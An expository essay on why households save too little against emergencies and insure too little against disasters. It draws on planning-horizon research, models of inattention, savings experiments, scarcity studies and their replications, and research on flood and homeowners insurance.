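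Pessimism can also shorten a program's planning horizon. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that lowering γ is equivalent to planning as if every step carried a fixed chance of landing in the worst possible situation, whatever the program does. If that situation includes an empty account, saving is no protection against it. Marshall's peasant, who expected stronger men to take his savings, reasoned the same way. A pessimistic prior therefore raises saving only if the agent is more afraid of needing its reserves than of losing them.

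Recent experiments show that a short planning horizon can seriously hurt performance on its own. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested simulated robot arms that planned by imagining five steps ahead. Even with a perfect simulator instead of a learned model, success fell from 92 to 41 percent when the target moved from 5 to 20 steps away. With a learned model and the tasks' final goals as targets, imagining all the way to the goal raised success from 30 to 47 percent, even though errors built up. Supplying nearby intermediate targets raised it to 76 percent.

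Other systems do best with a horizon of intermediate length. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon on four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 9 to 86 percent lower than at the system's usual setting. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planner that failed because of how it scored its options, not because of its horizon. Its success rate fell from 94 to 26 percent as the goal moved further away, but stayed at 98 percent when it scored options by a learned estimate of how long the goal would take to reach. With a less accurate model of the world, this scoring method did worse than a simpler one.

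A limited planner can also look far ahead in less detail. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared a detailed model that predicted a robot's future in many small steps with a coarse model that predicted it in a single jump. The detailed model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the coarse one was more accurate beyond a second and a half. Keeping three months of expenses in cash is a coarse plan, since a household can follow it without imagining any particular emergency.

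## Inattention and limited financial knowledge

A rule of thumb about emergency savings helps only households that think about emergencies. In the previous section's noise model, an agent considers every future event but sees distant ones poorly. People also overlook some events entirely, such as next year's car registration or the chance of losing a job, which can lower their saving. Many also don't know how interest or inflation works, which can lower it too.

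### Ignoring what seems too small to matter

Gabaix (2023), in *Behavioral Macroeconomics Via Sparse Dynamic Programming*, models an agent that acts on a simplified picture of the world. The agent starts from a default picture in which its income and the interest rate never change. It then considers adding one variable at a time and gives each an attention m, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully considered). Thinking is costly, so the agent attends to a variable only if ignoring it would distort its decision enough. In the version that Gabaix recommends,

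m = max(1 − (k/e)², 0)

Here e is how much the variable would typically change the decision if the agent paid full attention, and k is the agent's threshold. Both are shares of the decision's usual size. Gabaix guesses that k is about 5 percent for most people. He cites an experiment in which people were more willing to make an extra trip to save $5 on a $15 calculator than on a $125 jacket.

Gabaix's main example is an agent that decides each year how much to spend while its income and the interest rate vary. By default, it spends roughly its average income plus the interest on its wealth. With his numbers, a typical change in the interest rate should alter its spending by about 2 percent, and a typical change in income by about 9.5 percent. If k is 5 percent, the agent ignores the interest rate, and its attention to income is 0.72.

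The level of income and the risk to income are separate variables in this model. An agent can respond to every raise and pay cut and still plan as if its future income were certain. In Gabaix's online appendix, the precautionary part of the agent's saving is

m × (A/2) × (r/R)² × σ²/(R − ρ)²

where m is now attention to income risk, A is absolute risk aversion, r is the interest rate and R is 1 + r. The variance of yearly income shocks is σ², and ρ is the share of a shock that remains a year later. When m is 0, precautionary saving disappears. Gabaix concludes that the agent saves too little against income shocks compared with a rational one.

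Income risk is easy to ignore because it should change each year's spending only slightly. With Gabaix's interest rate, risk aversion and ρ, and shocks with a standard deviation of a fifth of yearly spending, precautionary saving is under half a percent of yearly spending, far below a 5 percent threshold. Over 20 years it would add up to about a month's spending, even without interest, but an agent that judges each year separately never considers the total.

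The effects are larger in the two-period model from the first section, where the household has only one year to build its buffer. The table applies Gabaix's rule to that model, with a risk aversion of 3, no impatience and a k of 5 percent of income.

| Standard deviation of next year's income | Saving with full attention | Attention to risk | Saving with limited attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.0% | 0 | 0% |
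| 0.25 | 4.7% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 6.8% | 0.45 | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 0.83 | 9.9% |

The household starts to save once the standard deviation passes about 0.26, which corresponds to a 7 percent chance of losing a whole year's income. Inattention therefore does the most relative harm to households with moderate risks, while those with obviously high risks save almost as much as they should.

This result depends on the default, much as the noise model's result depended on the prior. If the agent's default were the average risk people face, it would save an average buffer, and its only mistake would be failing to adjust for unusual risks. Gabaix admits that economists have no good theory of defaults. The agent also has to know roughly how much a variable matters before it can decide whether to ignore it. Gabaix suggests that people make big mistakes when they misjudge this, for example by assuming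 that thinking about retirement would not help them.

Gabaix's retirement example shows how inattention can delay saving for too long. An agent earns 100 a year for 40 years and then receives 80 a year for 20 years, with no interest. It should save about 7 a year from the start and retire with 267. If it ignores anything that would change its yearly spending by less than 10, it saves nothing for the first 20 years. By then it has fewer years over which to spread the coming loss of income, so the yearly change reaches the threshold and it starts saving. It retires with only 100. The agent is not impatient, since it spreads the wealth it has evenly over the rest of its life. In a survey that Gabaix cites, 23 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they had calculated how much they needed for retirement, compared with 51 percent of those aged 45 to 59.

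### Reminders to save

*Getting to the Top of Mind* (Karlan, McConnell and colleagues, 2010) models inattention to large, irregular expenses. In the model, people foresee everyday spending but overlook some of these expenses without realizing it.

Suppose someone earns $1,200 a month for three months and has a $1,000 expense each month, such as school fees or a medical bill. That leaves $200 a month to live on. If they overlook one of the expenses, they think they can afford to live on $533 a month, so they borrow $333 in the first month. When the forgotten bill arrives, they have to give up one of the remaining expenses or live on $33 a month.

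A reminder would help this person, but it should do nothing for someone who remembers the bill and prefers to spend the money now, unless it also makes temptation easier to resist. The researchers therefore tested reminders with three banks, whose clients had just opened accounts designed to help them reach a savings goal. Karlan's 2016 registration of the trials lists 9,376 clients in Bolivia, 2,775 in Peru and 1,409 in the Philippines, for a total of 13,560. The Philippine bank generally locked the money until clients reached the amount and date they had chosen. The other two paid extra interest to clients who made every monthly deposit. Each bank randomly chose which clients to remind, by letter in Peru and by text message elsewhere.

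Reminders raised the amount saved by 6 percent, though the estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also made clients 3 percentage points more likely to reach their goal, from a base of 55 percent according to Innovations for Poverty Action. Average balances were $100 or less, so the gain was at most about $6 per client. Karlan and colleagues could not see clients' other savings and debts, so they don't know whether total saving rose. The study also covered only people who had already decided to save.

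The evidence that reminders work through attention is mixed. In Peru, letters that mentioned the client's own goal raised savings by 16 percent, while letters that did not mention it had no effect. But the bank also gave some clients a photograph of their goal, or a jigsaw puzzle of it with one piece for each deposit, and neither gift raised savings. In Bolivia, only messages that mentioned a financial incentive worked, and J-PAL reports that the overall effect on balances was not statistically significant. The 2010 version of the paper presented the results as support for the model. The version published in 2016 is more cautious and describes the results as ones that "do not map neatly into existing models".

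Reminders can also backfire. In a Romanian field experiment, Andrieş and Walker (2022) found no evidence that text messages encouraged saving, and found that they discouraged it among people who had set themselves a goal. Andrieş and Walker suggest that the messages drew attention to how unrealistic some of the goals were.

### Automatic enrollment

Employers can also raise saving without getting workers' attention, by changing what happens when workers do nothing. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a tax-favored retirement plan, unless they opted out. Participation was 86 percent among these employees, compared with 49 percent among earlier hires with similar time at the company.

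Early comparisons like this one overstate the lasting effect, partly because people who have to sign themselves up often do so later. At a company described in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, participation among employees hired before automatic enrollment rose from about 55 percent in their second month to 80 percent by their twentieth.

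Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same final balance, after subtracting withdrawals and any employer contributions the employee forfeited by leaving early. They assumed that people behave the same way in every later job.

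Early research on automatic enrollment and automatic increases extrapolated from workers' first year of employment. Doing the same, and assuming that 85 percent of workers accept automatic increases, gives an estimate that these policies raise saving by 2.6 percent of income. The full calculation gave 0.6 percent overall. The gain was 0.6 percent of income for automatic enrollment alone, 0.2 percent for adding automatic increases to it, and 0.8 percent for introducing both together.

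The difference has several causes. Depending on the firm, 43 to 90 percent of new employees left within five years, some before automatic enrollment had begun. Workers who left cashed out 42 percent of their balances. When a balance was below $1,000, the employer could close the account and mail a check without asking, and almost all of that money left the retirement system. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43 percent of workers accepted the first automatic increase. Nine firms are a small sample, but using the higher acceptance rates Vanguard reports would add only 0.4 points at the firms with automatic increases.

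Choi and colleagues count cashed-out money as lost, which makes sense when measuring retirement savings. But if a worker loses a job and spends the money on rent, it has served as emergency savings, despite the penalty for early withdrawal. Automatic enrollment may therefore do more for emergency savings than its small effect on retirement wealth suggests.

Workers' responses to defaults fit Gabaix's model only partly. As the model predicts, people notice when a default costs them a lot. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues found that 75 percent of employees had opted out of that default a year after being hired. But automatic increases usually raise contributions by just 1 percent of income a year, well below a 5 percent threshold, and most workers still did not accept them. They may have been thinking of the whole series of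 increases, which at some firms continued until contributions reached 15 percent of income.

### What people know about money

Workers also need to know something about money to judge whether a default is good for them. Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell devised the standard test of this knowledge for a 2004 survey of Americans over 50. In shortened form, its three questions are:

1. If you leave $100 in an account at 2 percent interest for five years, will you have more than $102, exactly $102 or less?
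2. If your account pays 1 percent and inflation is 2 percent, will the money buy more, the same or less after a year?
3. Is a single company's stock usually a safer investment than a stock mutual fund, which holds shares in many companies?

The correct answers are "more", "less" and "no". About a third of people in the 2004 survey got all three right. A little over four in ten did in the Federal Reserve's 2019 Survey of Consumer Finances, according to Lusardi and Mitchell's review, *The Importance of Financial Literacy* (2023). The TIAA Institute and the Global Financial Literacy Excellence Center run a yearly test with 28 questions. Americans answered 49 percent of them correctly in 2025, about the same as in 2017.

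The first question does not test whether people understand compounding, which is interest earned on past interest. Someone who simply adds $2 of interest each year gets $110, which is only 41 cents too low and still leads to the right answer. The error grows with time and the interest rate. Economists call the tendency to make it exponential-growth bias.

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe how a person perceives the growth of $1 over t years at an interest rate i:

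perceived value = (1 + αi)^t + (1 − α)it

"Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption" (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) uses a parameter, α, to describe how fully a person accounts for compound interest. Someone with an α of 1 compounds correctly, while someone with an α of 0 assumes that savings earn the same amount of interest each year. The paper estimates that about a third of Americans have an α of 0.

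| | Correct | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 saved at 5% for 1 year | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| $10,000 saved at 5% for 30 years | $43,219 | $25,000 |
| $1,000 owed at 20% for 5 years, with no payments | $2,488 | $2,000 |
| Amount to invest now at 5% to have $100,000 in 30 years | $23,138 | $40,000 |

Someone with an α of 0.5 would expect the $10,000 to grow to $28,476 in 30 years.

The last row shows that this bias can raise saving as well as lower it. Someone determined to have $100,000 will set aside too much because they underestimate the interest they will earn. But the same mistake makes a $100,000 payment due in 30 years seem worth $40,000 today instead of $23,138, so someone who expects a large pension or high future wages will feel richer than they are and spend more.

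Levy and Tasoff found that people with stronger exponential-growth bias had accumulated fewer assets. In a 2019 study, Goda, Levy and colleagues found that both this bias and present bias predicted lower retirement savings, even after controlling for financial literacy and cognitive ability. They calculated that removing both biases would be associated with about 12 percent more retirement savings. Neither finding proves that exponential-growth bias lowers saving. *Financial Illiteracy and Pension Contributions* (Song, 2020) provides better evidence from an experiment in rural China, in which explaining compound interest raised people's pension contributions by roughly 40 percent.

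Compounding adds little to an emergency fund that a household may need within a year. It matters more for card debt, which can prevent a household from building the fund at all.

### Whether financial knowledge causes saving

People who score well on tests of financial knowledge usually plan more and hold more wealth, but they may have learned about money because they had some to manage. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 201 studies, Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer found that financial education explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in people's financial behavior, and that even long courses had almost no effect 20 months later. Test scores predicted behavior much better, but in the researchers' own surveys the link was much weaker once they accounted for traits such as willingness to plan.

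Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in 2022, after many more randomized trials had appeared. They combined 76 trials with over 160,000 participants. Financial education raised knowledge by about 0.2 standard deviations and improved financial behavior by about 0.1, with no sign that the effects faded quickly. Because the trials assigned people to courses at random, the gains can't be explained by better savers choosing to enroll.

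The two results differ less than they seem to, because they use different units. In a trial that gives lessons to half of its participants, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations explains only about 0.25 percent of the variation in behavior. The later evidence shows that financial education changes behavior, but the average change is small, so education alone is unlikely to close a large gap in savings.

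Some people may also have good reason not to learn about finance. In *Optimal Financial Knowledge and Wealth Inequality* (2017), Lusardi, Michaud and Mitchell model people who can spend time and money on knowledge that earns them a higher return on their savings, but that fades unless they keep it up. If learning costs $300 a year and raises returns by 2 percentage points, it pays only for someone with more than $15,000 to invest. Social Security replaces a larger share of income for low earners, so they need less private wealth and gain less from learning. They therefore learn less and earn lower returns, which widens the gap between them and richer households. The researchers attribute 30 to 40 percent of inequality in retirement wealth to differences in financial knowledge.

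By the same reasoning, an emergency fund gives people little reason to study finance, because an extra 2 percentage points of interest on $3,000 is worth $60 a year.

### Which of these gaps a capable system could fill

Some of these failures come from missing information. The effect of inflation, the safety of a mutual fund and the rules of an employer's plan are written down, and a system that can search for them could learn them with almost no effort. That would remove most of the reason for staying ignorant in the model of Lusardi, Michaud and Mitchell. Exponential-growth bias is a minor computational limit, since any program that can run a line of arithmetic avoids it.

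Forgotten expenses are partly an information problem. A system with access to a household's bills and calendar could list expenses such as school fees and car registration. It could also look up how often boilers fail, but not when the household's own boiler will fail.

Access to information does not remove sparse attention, which is a limit on computing, because an agent has to think of a question before it can look up the answer. If thinking took less effort, so that k fell from 5 to 1 percent, the household in the earlier table with a standard deviation of 0.2 would save 2.7 percent of its income instead of nothing. But any system that cannot consider everything needs a default assumption about the rest, and one that assumes a steady income will still neglect risks below its threshold.

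## Scarcity and attention to immediate needs

Gabaix's agent neglects a risk because it seems too small to think about. People can also neglect a risk because something more urgent is on their minds. In their 2013 book *Scarcity*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that being short of money has this effect on anyone.

Suppose a family is $200 short of this month's rent. The parents think about little else, and they handle the problem well by comparing prices, cutting back on groceries and tracking every dollar. Meanwhile, they neglect less urgent matters. Chicago Booth's *Does Being Poor Lead to Poor Decisions?* gives the example of skipping a car's routine maintenance, which can lead to an expensive repair later. The parents also take out a payday loan to cover the rent, hardly thinking about the $30 fee. Two weeks later they owe $230, so their next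 shortage is larger and takes up even more of their attention.

Mullainathan and Shafir use the word "tunneling" for concentrating on an urgent shortage at the expense of everything else. They also argue that money worries use up "bandwidth", or mental capacity. In a 2014 article in Scientific American Mind, they describe two parts of bandwidth: cognitive capacity, which people use to reason and solve problems, and executive control, which they use to plan, pay attention and hold back impulses.

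A lack of money can lead to the same loan without tunneling or lost bandwidth. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* points out that people may look impatient after a drought simply because they need to eat, even if their preferences have not changed. A family that has thought carefully about the fee may still borrow to avoid eviction. Evidence of tunneling has to show that people who are short of money overlook something they would otherwise have noticed, while evidence of lost bandwidth has to show that they do worse at tasks unrelated to their finances.

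### Borrowing in games

In 2012, Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir tested the theory with games in which they randomly made players "rich" or "poor". In one game, 68 people shot blueberries at targets. Rich players had 150 shots, or 15 per level, and poor players had 30, or 3 per level. Some players could exceed a level's allowance by borrowing, but each extra shot reduced their overall budget by two shots.

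Poor players took longer to aim. Those who could not borrow earned 2.31 points per shot, compared with 1.67 for rich players. When players could borrow, poor players borrowed 24 percent of their budget and rich players borrowed 2 percent. Poor players' earnings fell to 1.77 points per shot. The researchers concluded that scarcity had made poor players focus on the current level and overlook how borrowing would hurt them later.

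In *An exercise in self-replication* (2019), Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated all five of their 2012 experiments with roughly 900 to 1,500 people in each. Nine of the 13 original results held up, two were much weaker and two did not replicate. Poor players again borrowed far more than rich ones, but the evidence that they neglected anything was weak. In the original blueberry game, poor players who aimed for longer also borrowed more, which suggested that concentrating on one level made them neglect later ones. This correlation disappeared in the replication. In a trivia game, previews of the next question had originally helped only rich players, but in the replication the difference between rich and poor was small and not statistically significant.

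*Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) showed that the rules of the blueberry game could also have produced the extra borrowing without any change in attention. Players could borrow only after using up a level's allowance. Poor players reached that point on 45 percent of levels and rich players on 2 percent. When they reached it, poor players borrowed 69 percent of the time, while rich players always did. In the data from the large replication, the two groups were equally accurate on the first three shots of each level. Rich players had a lower average because they also took later shots, when few targets were left.

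Since only 40 percent of rich players had the chance to borrow, those who did may have been unusual. To avoid this problem, tho Pesch and colleagues ran a new version with 174 people, who all had the same ten chances to buy insurance. Players could give up shots to protect a separate stock of points from a drought that had a 50 percent chance of destroying it. Eight of the policies were worth more on average than the shots given up for them, and two were worth less. Poor players bought 4.7 of the eight good policies and rich players 4.9, a difference too small to matter. Poor players were also less likely to buy the bad ones.

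The insurance experiment is the closest of these games to precautionary saving, because players gave up something now to protect themselves later. Its result counts against tunneling, but the offer stayed on the screen during play, whereas a family worrying about rent has to think of its emergency fund without a prompt.

### Money worries and mental performance

Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues tested the claim about bandwidth in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), with about 100 shoppers at a New Jersey mall in each experiment. The shoppers imagined that their car needed a repair, which cost about $150 for some and about $1,500 for others, and considered how they would pay for it. They also took a test of executive control and Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which they completed patterns of shapes.

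Mani and colleagues divided shoppers into a richer and a poorer half by income, adjusted for household size. The two halves did about equally well after considering the cheap repair, but the poorer half did much worse after considering the expensive one. The effects ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 standard deviations, which the researchers compare to 13 IQ points or losing a night's sleep. The same numbers had no such effect in problems that did not involve money, so the cause was not a fear of large numbers.

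Mani and colleagues also studied 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, who receive most of their income once a year, after the harvest. Before the harvest, 99 percent had loans, compared with 13 percent afterward. The same farmers solved 4.35 of 10 Raven's problems before the harvest and 5.45 after it. They also finished a numerical Stroop task in 131 seconds after the harvest, down from 146 before it. The task tests executive control by asking, for example, how many digits are in "5 5 5".

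Tiredness from the harvest does not explain the difference, since the results were almost the same among 316 farmers first tested after they had cut their cane but before they were paid. Practice does not explain most of it either. Another 100 farmers tested only after the harvest had Raven's scores and Stroop times similar to the post-harvest results of farmers tested twice.

The mall result has not held up well. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues repeated 20 scarcity studies online with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals, and got a significant result in only four (*Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, 2021). Collins notes that one of the mall experiments was among the failures, and argues that people should stop repeating the claim about 13 IQ points (*Replicating scarcity*, 2022).

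O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Correction for O'Donnell et al.*, withdrew one failed replication because its materials differed from the original's, and acknowledged that two of the original results had not been significant. That leaves four successful replications out of 17. The correction also fixed errors in the analysis that Shah and three other scarcity researchers had found, but this barely changed the estimates. They objected to the audit in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). In three of the four successful replications, researchers made participants feel financially constrained and then asked them to make a financial or consumer choice.

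Online exercises are a poor substitute for running out of money. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) surveyed 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less, randomly assigning each person to be contacted shortly before or shortly after payday. In the larger of their two studies, the typical person surveyed before payday had a third less in the bank, and had spent a third less in the past week, than the typical person surveyed after. Yet people did no worse before payday on the Stroop task that the Indian farmers had taken. Response times differed by 0.004 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05, compared with the difference of 1.12 standard deviations that Carvalho and colleagues calculated for the farmers.

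People surveyed before payday seemed more present-biased about money. When one of two payments could arrive immediately, they put $10.60 more of a $500 budget into it than people surveyed after payday did. But they were no more present-biased when choosing between a short survey soon and a longer one later. They also responded just as strongly to interest rates, which they would not have done if they had been neglecting the future. Carvalho and colleagues suspect that they chose more immediate money simply because they needed the cash.

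A shortage of money before payday lasts only days, and people know exactly when it will end, whereas debts before a harvest can last for months. An experiment with low-income factory workers in India suggests that relief from debt frees some attention. Supreet Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues paid some workers part of their wages early, and the workers used the money to pay off debts and buy essentials. Their output then rose by about 7 percent, or 0.11 standard deviations, and they made fewer careless mistakes. All workers in the experiment earned a fixed amount per item, so those paid early had no extra financial reason to work harder. The effect is much smaller than the one Mani and colleagues reported, though output at work and test scores measure different things.

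*The Psychology of Poverty* (Haushofer and Salicath, 2023) calls the evidence on how scarcity affects decisions "relatively weak". The best-supported findings are that people take more time over resources they are short of, and that they borrow more, even at a high cost, when they often run out. Money worries probably reduce mental performance somewhat, but the early estimates look far too high. The evidence is weakest for the claim that a shortage makes people overlook their future needs, which is the part of the theory that matters most for emergency savings. None of these studies measured whether people built up a reserve.

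### What tunneling would do to a buffer

If tunneling does occur, it weakens precautionary saving among the households that would benefit most from a buffer. Suppose a household has a relative risk aversion of 3, normally spends all its income and has a one-in-ten chance of losing half its income next year. If it has no savings, an extra dollar kept for next year is worth, on average, 1.7 times as much as a dollar spent now. If it already has three months' income in reserve, that ratio falls to about 1.14.

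In a standard model, a household that has run out of savings therefore has a strong reason to rebuild them. The table below shows this by applying the two-period formula from the first section each year. The household has a risk aversion of 3 and starts with no savings. It always expects to earn 1 the next year, with a standard deviation of 0.3. It earns 0.8 in the first year and 1 in every later year, and it pays no interest. D is always 1 with full attention, but with tunneling it drops to 0.6 whenever the household has less than 1 to spend after repaying its debts.

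| Savings at the end of the year, as a share of normal income | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | −3.3% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| Tunneling | −11.8% | −7.6% | −5.6% | −4.6% | −3.5% |

Both households borrow in the bad year, so borrowing during a shortage is not evidence of tunneling. The attentive household is out of debt a year later and then builds a buffer, while the tunneling household never gets out of debt, although it had only one bad year and faces the same risks.

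This trap exists only if D falls below about 0.67. If D fell only to 0.7, the household would be out of debt by the fourth year. The payday study gives little reason to expect such a large drop. Carvalho and colleagues ruled out an increase of more than about 1 percentage point in people's yearly discount rate before payday, whereas a D of 0.6 corresponds to a discount rate of 67 percent. A longer or more severe shortage might have a stronger effect.

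Lowering D is also a crude way to represent tunneling, which Shah and colleagues do not consider general impatience. They note that poor people often save for particular expenses. A family focused on school fees may save for them successfully. A general emergency fund is not tied to a particular bill, so it would be easier to neglect.

### Programs with tight budgets

Computer programs can also run short of resources such as time or tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Planning for later problems uses the same resources as the current task. A system with 10,000 tokens left and a task that needs 9,500 cannot finish the task if it uses 1,000 to work out what might go wrong. It would neglect the future as a tunneling person does, but only because it had too few tokens to do both.

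Tests of the rock-collecting program described earlier give an example of this. When the program could run fewer simulations, it did best with a shorter planning horizon. Because that horizon was the best choice with so few simulations, the tests don't show whether a shortage can make a program plan worse than its resources allow.

A test of that would have to give both groups the same choices, as tho Pesch and colleagues did with their players. A researcher could give two copies of a language model the same task and the same number of tokens, but tell one of them that it was about to run out. If that copy stopped checking for later problems that it still had enough tokens to check for, it would be showing something like tunneling. Tests of language-model agents close to insolvency, which a later section covers, are relevant, but an agent that is really running out of money also faces different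 choices from one that is not.

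## Underinsurance against rare disasters

Savings worth three months of expenses will cover a broken boiler or a short spell without work, but not a house that burns down. Few households could save enough to replace a home, and most of those that did would never need the money. Insurance is usually a cheaper way to prepare for these losses because it spreads the cost over many people. Economists can also test precaution more clearly with insurance than with savings, because they can compare the price of a policy with what it pays out.

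### Which losses to insure first

A deductible is the part of a loss that the household pays before the insurer pays anything, and a coverage limit is the most the insurer will pay. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, explains that insurers use deductibles and limits because they can't see how well people look after their homes. If they could, full insurance would be best in theory.

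Suppose a household has $300,000, including its house, and a relative risk aversion of 3. Each year it faces a 1-in-100 chance of a flood that would cost it L. The most it should pay for full insurance is the premium P that solves

(300,000 − P)⁻² = 0.99 × 300,000⁻² + 0.01 × (300,000 − L)⁻²

The left side is the household's utility with insurance, and the right side is its average utility without it. Both are multiplied by −2, so lower numbers are better. A fair premium equals the average payout, 0.01 × L.

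| Loss from the flood | Fair yearly premium | Most the household should pay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $5 | $5.01 | 1.0 |
| $60,000 | $600 | $840 | 1.4 |
| $150,000 | $1,500 | $4,400 | 2.9 |
| $225,000 | $2,250 | $20,250 | 9.0 |

Insuring the $500 loss is worth only a cent more than it costs, so the household should cover small losses from its buffer and insure large ones. If a subsidy lowers the premium below the fair price, even someone who doesn't mind risk should buy insurance.

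### Flood insurance below cost

Standard American homeowners policies exclude floods. Nearly all flood coverage comes from the federal National Flood Insurance Program, whose policies private companies sell at government rates. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2024) cites estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties are uninsured.

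*Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (Wagner, 2022) covers high-risk flood zones in 20 Atlantic and Gulf coast states from 2001 to 2017. Premiums there averaged about two-thirds of payouts, yet fewer than 60 percent of homeowners had a policy. Wagner estimates that only about half of homeowners would pay as much for insurance as their own expected payout, though this estimate extrapolates demand beyond the prices they actually faced.

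Wagner found no clear sign that homeowners go without insurance because they know their houses are safer than the official maps suggest. The test used reforms passed in 2012 and 2014 that raised premiums for older houses but not for those built to newer elevation rules. If homeowners had private knowledge of their risk, the safest would drop out as prices rose, and the average claim among those who stayed would go up. Each extra dollar of premium per $1,000 of coverage lowered the share of homeowners with insurance by 2.7 percentage points, but average claims showed no clear change.

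People did respond to risk they could see. At the same price, owners of houses built to the elevation rules were about 25 percent less likely than other owners to buy insurance, and their houses cost insurers 31 percent less.

Hurricane Katrina accounts for much of why flood insurance looks like a bargain. Without Katrina, average premiums and payouts were about equal. Wagner calculates that if people ignored the storm, that would explain about 45 percent of the gap between what they would pay for insurance and what it costs to provide. But households that judge flood insurance by ordinary years leave out the years when they need it most.

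Some owners may also react to price changes without comparing the new price with the risk. Collier, Huber and colleagues (2022) found in *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance* that about a quarter of a heavily subsidized group canceled their flood policies after a reform raised prices, although the policies still cost less than a fair rate. The cancellations closely followed negative news coverage of the reform.

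### Expecting public aid

Wagner finds that American disaster aid is too small to explain much of the shortfall in insurance, though a household that expects the government to pay for repairs has less reason to buy it. Grants to households from the federal disaster agency, FEMA, averaged $4,500 over the life of the program, with a cap of $33,000. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the average grant was $4,400 and the average flood insurance payout was $117,000. Aid would have to average about $54,000 to explain why so many people go without insurance. Homeowners in one survey that Wagner cites expected federal aid to cover about 10 percent of their damage, which is roughly what they would get, so overestimates of aid don't explain the shortfall either.

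Affordability also seems to have a limited effect. Incomes in high-risk flood zones are generally above average, and premiums are about 1 percent of median household income. Some poorer owners may be unable to pay, or may have so little equity that they would walk away from a ruined house. But about 45 percent of homeowners in the areas Wagner studied had no mortgage.

### Homes insured for less than they cost to rebuild

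People who buy insurance can still have too little of it. The Marshall Fire burned through suburbs between Denver and Boulder, Colorado, in December 2021. In *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance*, Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder (2025) examined the policies of 4,859 affected homeowners at 24 insurers. They estimate that 74 percent had too little coverage to rebuild after a total loss, and that 36 percent had less than three-quarters of what they needed. In national surveys, three-quarters of homeowners say they are confident that their insurance would cover the full cost of replacing their house.

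The best predictor of a shortfall in coverage was which company a homeowner had chosen, because insurers use different methods to estimate rebuilding costs, and customers seem to accept the estimate in the quote. Building costs rose sharply after the fire, but the increase explains only part of the shortfall. New policies fell short as often as old ones, so people had not simply failed to update their coverage. Most higher-income households were also underinsured.

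Suppose one company quotes $2,000 for $400,000 of coverage and another quotes $2,200 for $500,000. The second charges less for each dollar of coverage, but someone who looks only at the premium will choose the first. Cookson and colleagues tested whether people shop this way by estimating two prices for each homeowner at every insurer. The first was the premium for the coverage the homeowner would probably have ended up with at that company, and the second was the company's premium for the coverage the homeowner actually had. Only the first price predicted which insurer people chose. If they had deliberately chosen low coverage, they should have looked for the lowest premium for that amount, and only the second price should have predicted their choice. The researchers call this pattern "coverage neglect", and estimate that avoiding it would be worth $290 a year to the average homeowner, or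 about 10 percent of the premium.

Among homeowners whose homes the fire destroyed, each additional 10 percentage points of underinsurance reduced the likelihood of filing for a rebuilding permit within a year by 4 percentage points. The researchers separated this effect from that of homeowners' own finances by using differences in how much coverage each insurer usually provided.

Shopping for low premiums also affects what companies offer. Cookson warns in Fortune (2025) that insurers can cut prices by selling less coverage when customers look only at the premium. Cheaper policies may be growing more tempting. KUNC's *Many Colorado homeowners are underinsured* (2025), written by the researchers, reports that premiums in the state rose by nearly 60 percent in five years.

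Sellers can also push people toward too much coverage. *The Influence of Sellers on Contract Choice* (Collier and Ragin, 2018) found that about 12 percent of new customers in the federal flood program chose coverage limits above the cost of replacing their homes. The share ranged from zero to one-third across companies, although all of them sold the same product at the same rates.

### Treating a small chance as no chance

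The decision to buy no flood insurance at all needs a different explanation. In the 1970s, Paul Slovic, Howard Kunreuther and others proposed that people treat a risk as zero when its probability falls below some threshold. A 1 percent annual chance of a flood may fall below that threshold. Over a 30-year mortgage, the same risk adds up to a 26 percent chance of at least one flood, but people who decide about insurance one year at a time may never think about the longer period.

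Surveys that Wagner cites are consistent with this idea. About 40 percent of residents in high-risk zones said they were "not at all worried" about flooding in the next decade, and 60 to 70 percent of coastal homeowners thought their risk was lower than FEMA's model estimates. Respondents may have dismissed a risk they knew about or never learned how large it was.

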